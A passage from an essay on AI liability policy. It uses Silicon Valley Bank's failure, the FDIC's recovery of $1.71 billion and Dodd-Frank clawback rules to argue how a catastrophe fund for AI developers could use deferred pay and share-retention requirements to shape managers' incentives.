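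In August 2026, a federal judge let the FDIC keep $1.71 billion claimed by SVB's parent company, finding that managers had negligently put yield ahead of safety (Williams, 2026, *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*). Law360's *Judge Says Risky Investments Wipe SVB's $1.7B FDIC Claim* reports that the parent's investment strategy had cost the bank over $5 billion. The ruling came more than three years after the bank failed, and the sum is about a tenth of the $16.7 billion. The FDIC also had the advantage of already holding the money. Because the parent was bankrupt, the loss fell largely on its creditors, who had not chosen the bank's investments.

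Much less money can be recovered from managers. Law360's *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told* reports that the former chief executive had sold nearly $30 million of stock while regulators were downgrading the bank's risk management. Recovering all of that money would have covered less than 0.2% of the cost of the guarantee.

Recovering pay is therefore a way to deter managers rather than to fund victims. It can work even when the company has nothing left and a clawback loan is useless. It also reaches people who might leave with their bonuses before a loan came due. But when a catastrophe is rare, the average incentive to prevent it is small. If a manager stood to lose $60 million, halving a 1% yearly risk would be worth $300,000 a year to them. A bonus for launching a model early could easily exceed that. Managers may fear the lawsuit and the disgrace more than that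 figure suggests.

If the company has to repay the fund, the fund doesn't need to prove that any individual was at fault. The company already owes the damages, and the loan only gives it more time to pay them. The cost falls on whoever owns the shares when the catastrophe happens, because the share price should drop as soon as investors expect the company to repay. Owners who sold earlier avoid this loss, but a fund could expose some of them to it by requiring founders and large investors to keep part of their shares for several years after each major model release.

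The Dodd-Frank rule also takes managers' pay only after a liquidation, which gives them another reason to seek a rescue. *Recoupment Under Dodd-Frank*, a law review comment, argues that the rule perpetuates "Too Big To Fail", and this gap could be one way it does so. An AI fund should avoid the gap, and could do so by holding back part of senior managers' pay each year and keeping it if the developer ever needed a loan.
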